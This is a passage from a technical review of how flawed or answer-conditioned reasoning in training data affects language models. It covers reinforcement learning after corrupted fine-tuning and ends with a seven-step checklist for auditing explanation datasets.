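#### Flawed explanations from valid training data

Training a model only on correct explanations doesn't guarantee that its own will be sound. Puduppully and colleagues trained one model only on correct solutions. Among its right answers, the share with invalid solutions rose from 0.5% on problems with 15 operations to 31.6% (750 of 2,376) on problems with 23.

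Some flawed solutions reached the correct answer by coincidence. In one problem, each salt marsh has 21 manatees, and each manatee has 18 ilea and 21 salivary glands. To find the number of organs per manatee, a solution should add the ilea and the glands, but it would get the same sum if it mistakenly added the ilea and the number of manatees per marsh. In other solutions, a later multiplication by zero cancelled the error.

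The figure of 31.6% needs some care, because in 352 of the 750 cases the program couldn't parse the solution. Another 384, or 16% of all right answers, passed every check of form and arithmetic and failed only when the program compared them with the problem. Coincidences are also unusually common in this dataset because its arithmetic wraps around at 23, allowing only 23 different values.

Still, this is a warning for methods like STaR, in which each round's right answers become the next round's training data. A filter that checks only the final answer would have kept all 750 solutions. As the model moves on to harder problems, the share of flawed explanations among those kept may rise, even if nobody shows the model an answer.

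### Reinforcement learning after flawed training

Many developers train a model on explanations and then use reinforcement learning that rewards right answers. In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (SFT is supervised fine-tuning, or ordinary training on examples), Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) tested whether reinforcement learning can repair damage from the earlier training. They used OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, and GSM8K.

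They collected mistakes the model had made, such as multiplying instead of dividing or leaving out a step. A program then inserted these mistakes into correct solutions and recalculated everything that followed. This produced 361 training sets. One was uncorrupted, and the other 360 covered every combination of six kinds of mistake, two positions, ten corruption rates and three ways of pairing right or wrong steps with right or wrong answers.

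Before reinforcement learning, models trained on correct solutions averaged 43.6% accuracy, while those trained with every solution corrupted averaged 13.8%. After reinforcement learning on the original GSM8K problems, average accuracy was about 60% at every corruption rate, and the worst of the 361 training sets led to accuracy only 1.8 points below that of the uncorrupted set. Accuracy before reinforcement learning had almost no correlation with accuracy after it. In all these results, a problem counted as solved if either of two attempts was right.

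Misra and colleagues got better results with even less training, using just eight three-line examples of addition with wrong sums, such as 655 + 115 = 26. After reinforcement learning, the model reached 69.3%, compared with 60.7% after training on all the correct GSM8K solutions and 35.0% with no examples. They conclude that the first stage teaches the form of a solution and reinforcement learning teaches the reasoning. They suspect that long training on detailed solutions makes the model less likely to explore other approaches.

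Before reinforcement learning, the damage depended on the kind of flaw. Correct steps followed by a wrong answer did the most damage, and wrong steps followed by the right answer did the least. Filtering out examples with wrong answers would therefore have removed the most damaging ones here. Errors in the first equation also did more damage than errors in the last.

These results come from one small model on one fairly easy dataset, with a reward that requires known answers, and they measure accuracy rather than the quality of the explanations. When Valmeekam and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to a maze model trained on correct logs, its accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its right answers with valid logs fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Reinforcement learning may therefore repair a student's accuracy without making its explanations fit to read or reuse.

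### Why the results differ

No experiment has varied the task, the starting model and the kind of flaw together, so the following account is inferred from separate studies.

How much harm flawed explanations do probably depends mostly on the task. They do little harm when a model can find the answer without writing out intermediate results. This is consistent with the results on synthetic problems with few operations, on the easiest level of MATH-500, and on commonsense questions, where hints improved STaR's results and shuffled explanations still helped distilled students. The content of the explanation becomes important when each step depends on earlier ones, as in long calculations and competition problems.

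How much flawed explanations can harm a model depends on how well it already performs. A model trained from scratch has no existing method, so training on even an irrelevant log can work better than training on paths alone. Qwen3 8B already solved 95% of MATH-500, and training on answer-conditioned explanations seems to have replaced a working method with a worse one. Zelikman and colleagues started with a model that solved 3.1% of GSM8K problems when prompted with explained exemplars, so their hints could do little damage.

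A student can learn to ignore a log from another maze, because it never helps to predict the path. An explanation that states the right answer early is harder to ignore, because during training the student can predict the final answer by copying the early one. On a new problem, the early answer is only a guess, and the student has had less practice at deriving the right one. This would explain why deleting a single line helped so much, and why partly swapped logs were worse than fully swapped ones, since the student couldn't distinguish the correct logs from the swapped ones.

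If this is right, the problem should disappear when the student answers before it explains, as it did in Su and colleagues' dementia study, where the teacher had also seen the right label. But that remedy doesn't suit calculations, which the student has to write out before answering.

### Auditing a training set

These checks run from the cheapest to the most expensive:

1. Record how each explanation came about, including the teacher, the full prompt and whether the answer was visible. Look for indirect exposure too, such as a reference solution, a grader's feedback or a second attempt with a hint. Nobody can reliably recover this information from the text later.
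2. Compare each final answer with the answer key and with the last step of the explanation. Remove examples in which the steps lead to one answer and the text gives another.
3. Measure the answer-first rate. Take a few hundred questions, have the same teacher explain them without the answer, and compare the two rates. A clear rise is a reason to replace the answer-conditioned explanations. A small rise is reassuring only if the prompt didn't tell the teacher to hide the answer.
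4. Check a random sample step by step against the questions, since checking the arithmetic alone would miss steps that use the wrong quantity. Include extra examples from the hardest questions and from those that are easy to guess. If 300 randomly chosen explanations contain no flaws, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%.
5. Replace answer-conditioned explanations with answer-blind ones wherever the teacher can solve the question. For the rest, try a stronger teacher or leave the question out. If the answer has to be visible, tell the teacher to derive it from scratch and state it at the end.
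6. Train at least three trial students on each of three sets with the same questions: an answer-blind set, the set under audit and a set with only answers. Test them on problems harder than the training questions, because easy ones can hide the damage.
7. If reinforcement learning will follow, run a short version of it on each student and compare them again, since the ranking may change. Then repeat the fourth check on the explanations that the final model writes, particularly if they will train another model.
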